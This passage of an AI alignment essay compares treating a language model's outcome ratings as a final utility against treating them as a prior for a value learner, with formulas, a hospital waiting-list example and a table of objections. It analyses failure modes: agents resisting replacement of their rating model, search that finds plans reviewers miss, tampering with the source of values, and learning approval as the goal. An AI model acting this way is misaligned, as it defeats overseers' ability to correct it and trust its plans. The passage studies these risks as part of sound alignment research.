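Barnett accepted that the full problem, as Yudkowsky imagined it, involves considered values, but he regarded them as an ideal, not the minimum needed to avoid disaster. He noted that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with AI that performs limited tasks. Such an AI needs to identify which side effects people would object to, and their present judgements may be enough for that. This is Barnett's strongest reply, but it narrows the proposal. A model that can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of curing a disease is useful even if it is not a value function for every possible outcome.

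Another criticism is that both sides have too simple an idea of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and used preferences instead, which risks reducing complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. The review builds on Zhi-Xuan's 2024 critique of the "preferentist paradigm".

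Two people may both choose the train, one because she likes the view and the other because she promised her daughter she would stop flying. Only the second would feel she had done wrong by taking a cheap flight, but a record of their choices doesn't show this difference. A language model might capture the difference because it can take their reasons into account, but it loses that advantage if it outputs only a single score.

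Ahmed and colleagues also warn that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language-model judges could close off other ways for people to contest the values in a system. A review of papers can't show how often this happens, but the concern applies directly to Barnett's proposal, in which people affected by a rating have no part in making it.

### A final verdict or a revisable prior

An agent can use the same language model in two ways. Let $J(o)$ be the model's rating of outcome $o$. If the rating is final, the agent chooses

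$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,J(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to $o$. If the model supplies only a prior over candidate utility functions, the agent is a one-step version of Dewey's value learner and chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid D)\,U(o)$$

where $D$ is evidence from people. Nothing people do can change $J$ in the first formula. Their choices, complaints and corrections all enter the second through $D$.

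Developers could still replace the language model in the first design. But the agent would have no reason of its own to welcome this, because a future in which it follows different ratings usually scores worse on its current ones. A value learner, by contrast, treats a correction as information about the goal it already has.

Suppose a hospital asks each kind of agent for a plan to shorten its waiting lists. The language model rates a conventional plan at 70 and an unusual one at 98. The first agent adopts the unusual plan. The second gives a 10 per cent probability to candidates under which the unusual plan is worth −500, perhaps because it harms patients in a way the rating missed. Its expected value is then

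$$0.9 \times 98 + 0.1 \times (-500) = 38.2$$

so this agent prefers the conventional plan, or asks someone about the unusual one. That caution depends on calibration. If the agent's doubt falls below about 4.7 per cent, it adopts the unusual plan as well, and language models' stated uncertainty is often much too small.

Asking the reviewers helps only to the extent that their answers are reliable. Suppose they always approve a sound plan and catch a harmful one 80 per cent of the time. Their approval then lowers the probability of harm from 10 to about 2 per cent and raises the unusual plan's expected value to 85. But if the plan was found by searching for plans that reviewers like, they might catch the harm only 10 per cent of the time. The probability of harm after approval would then be about 9 per cent, and the expected value about 44. An agent that knew this would still refuse the plan,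 while one that assumed the reviewers would catch the harm 80 per cent of the time would go ahead.

In the discussion, Soares recalled an older argument of Yudkowsky's that makes the difficulty more general. An AI might consider two hypotheses, that its goal is what people value and that its goal is what people rate highly. The two agree on every case people can judge correctly, so any number of ratings of those cases would leave their relative odds unchanged. They differ on outcomes that look good but aren't, which people mistakenly rate highly. A learner that treats ratings as infallible will conclude from these cases that approval is the goal. To avoid this, somebody has to build in assumptions about when people are mistaken, which are the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

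The table compares how the two designs deal with the objections.

| Objection | Rating is final | Rating is a prior |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may not adopt the goal | Not met | Not met |
| The model misjudges a particular person or group | Not met | Met if the right hypothesis has enough probability and the evidence bears on it |
| Strong search finds outcomes that only seem good | Not met | Partly met, if the agent has enough doubt about unusual outcomes |
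| People's views would change on reflection | Not met | Partly met, if the evidence includes their later views |
| The AI may tamper with the source of its values | Not met | Not met by itself, since it may also influence the evidence |
| Preferences are a poor substitute for values | Not met | Not met if the evidence consists only of choices |

The prior does better on three objections and worse on none, but it takes more human effort. Much of the appeal of a fixed rating is that it can score millions of outcomes without anyone's help. A value learner could use the language model for routine decisions and ask people only about unusual or irreversible ones, though it would have to recognise them.

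If the right utility function is missing from the prior, the agent may also become nearly certain of a wrong one, as the travel assistant did. It is then almost as hard to correct as an agent that treats the rating as final.
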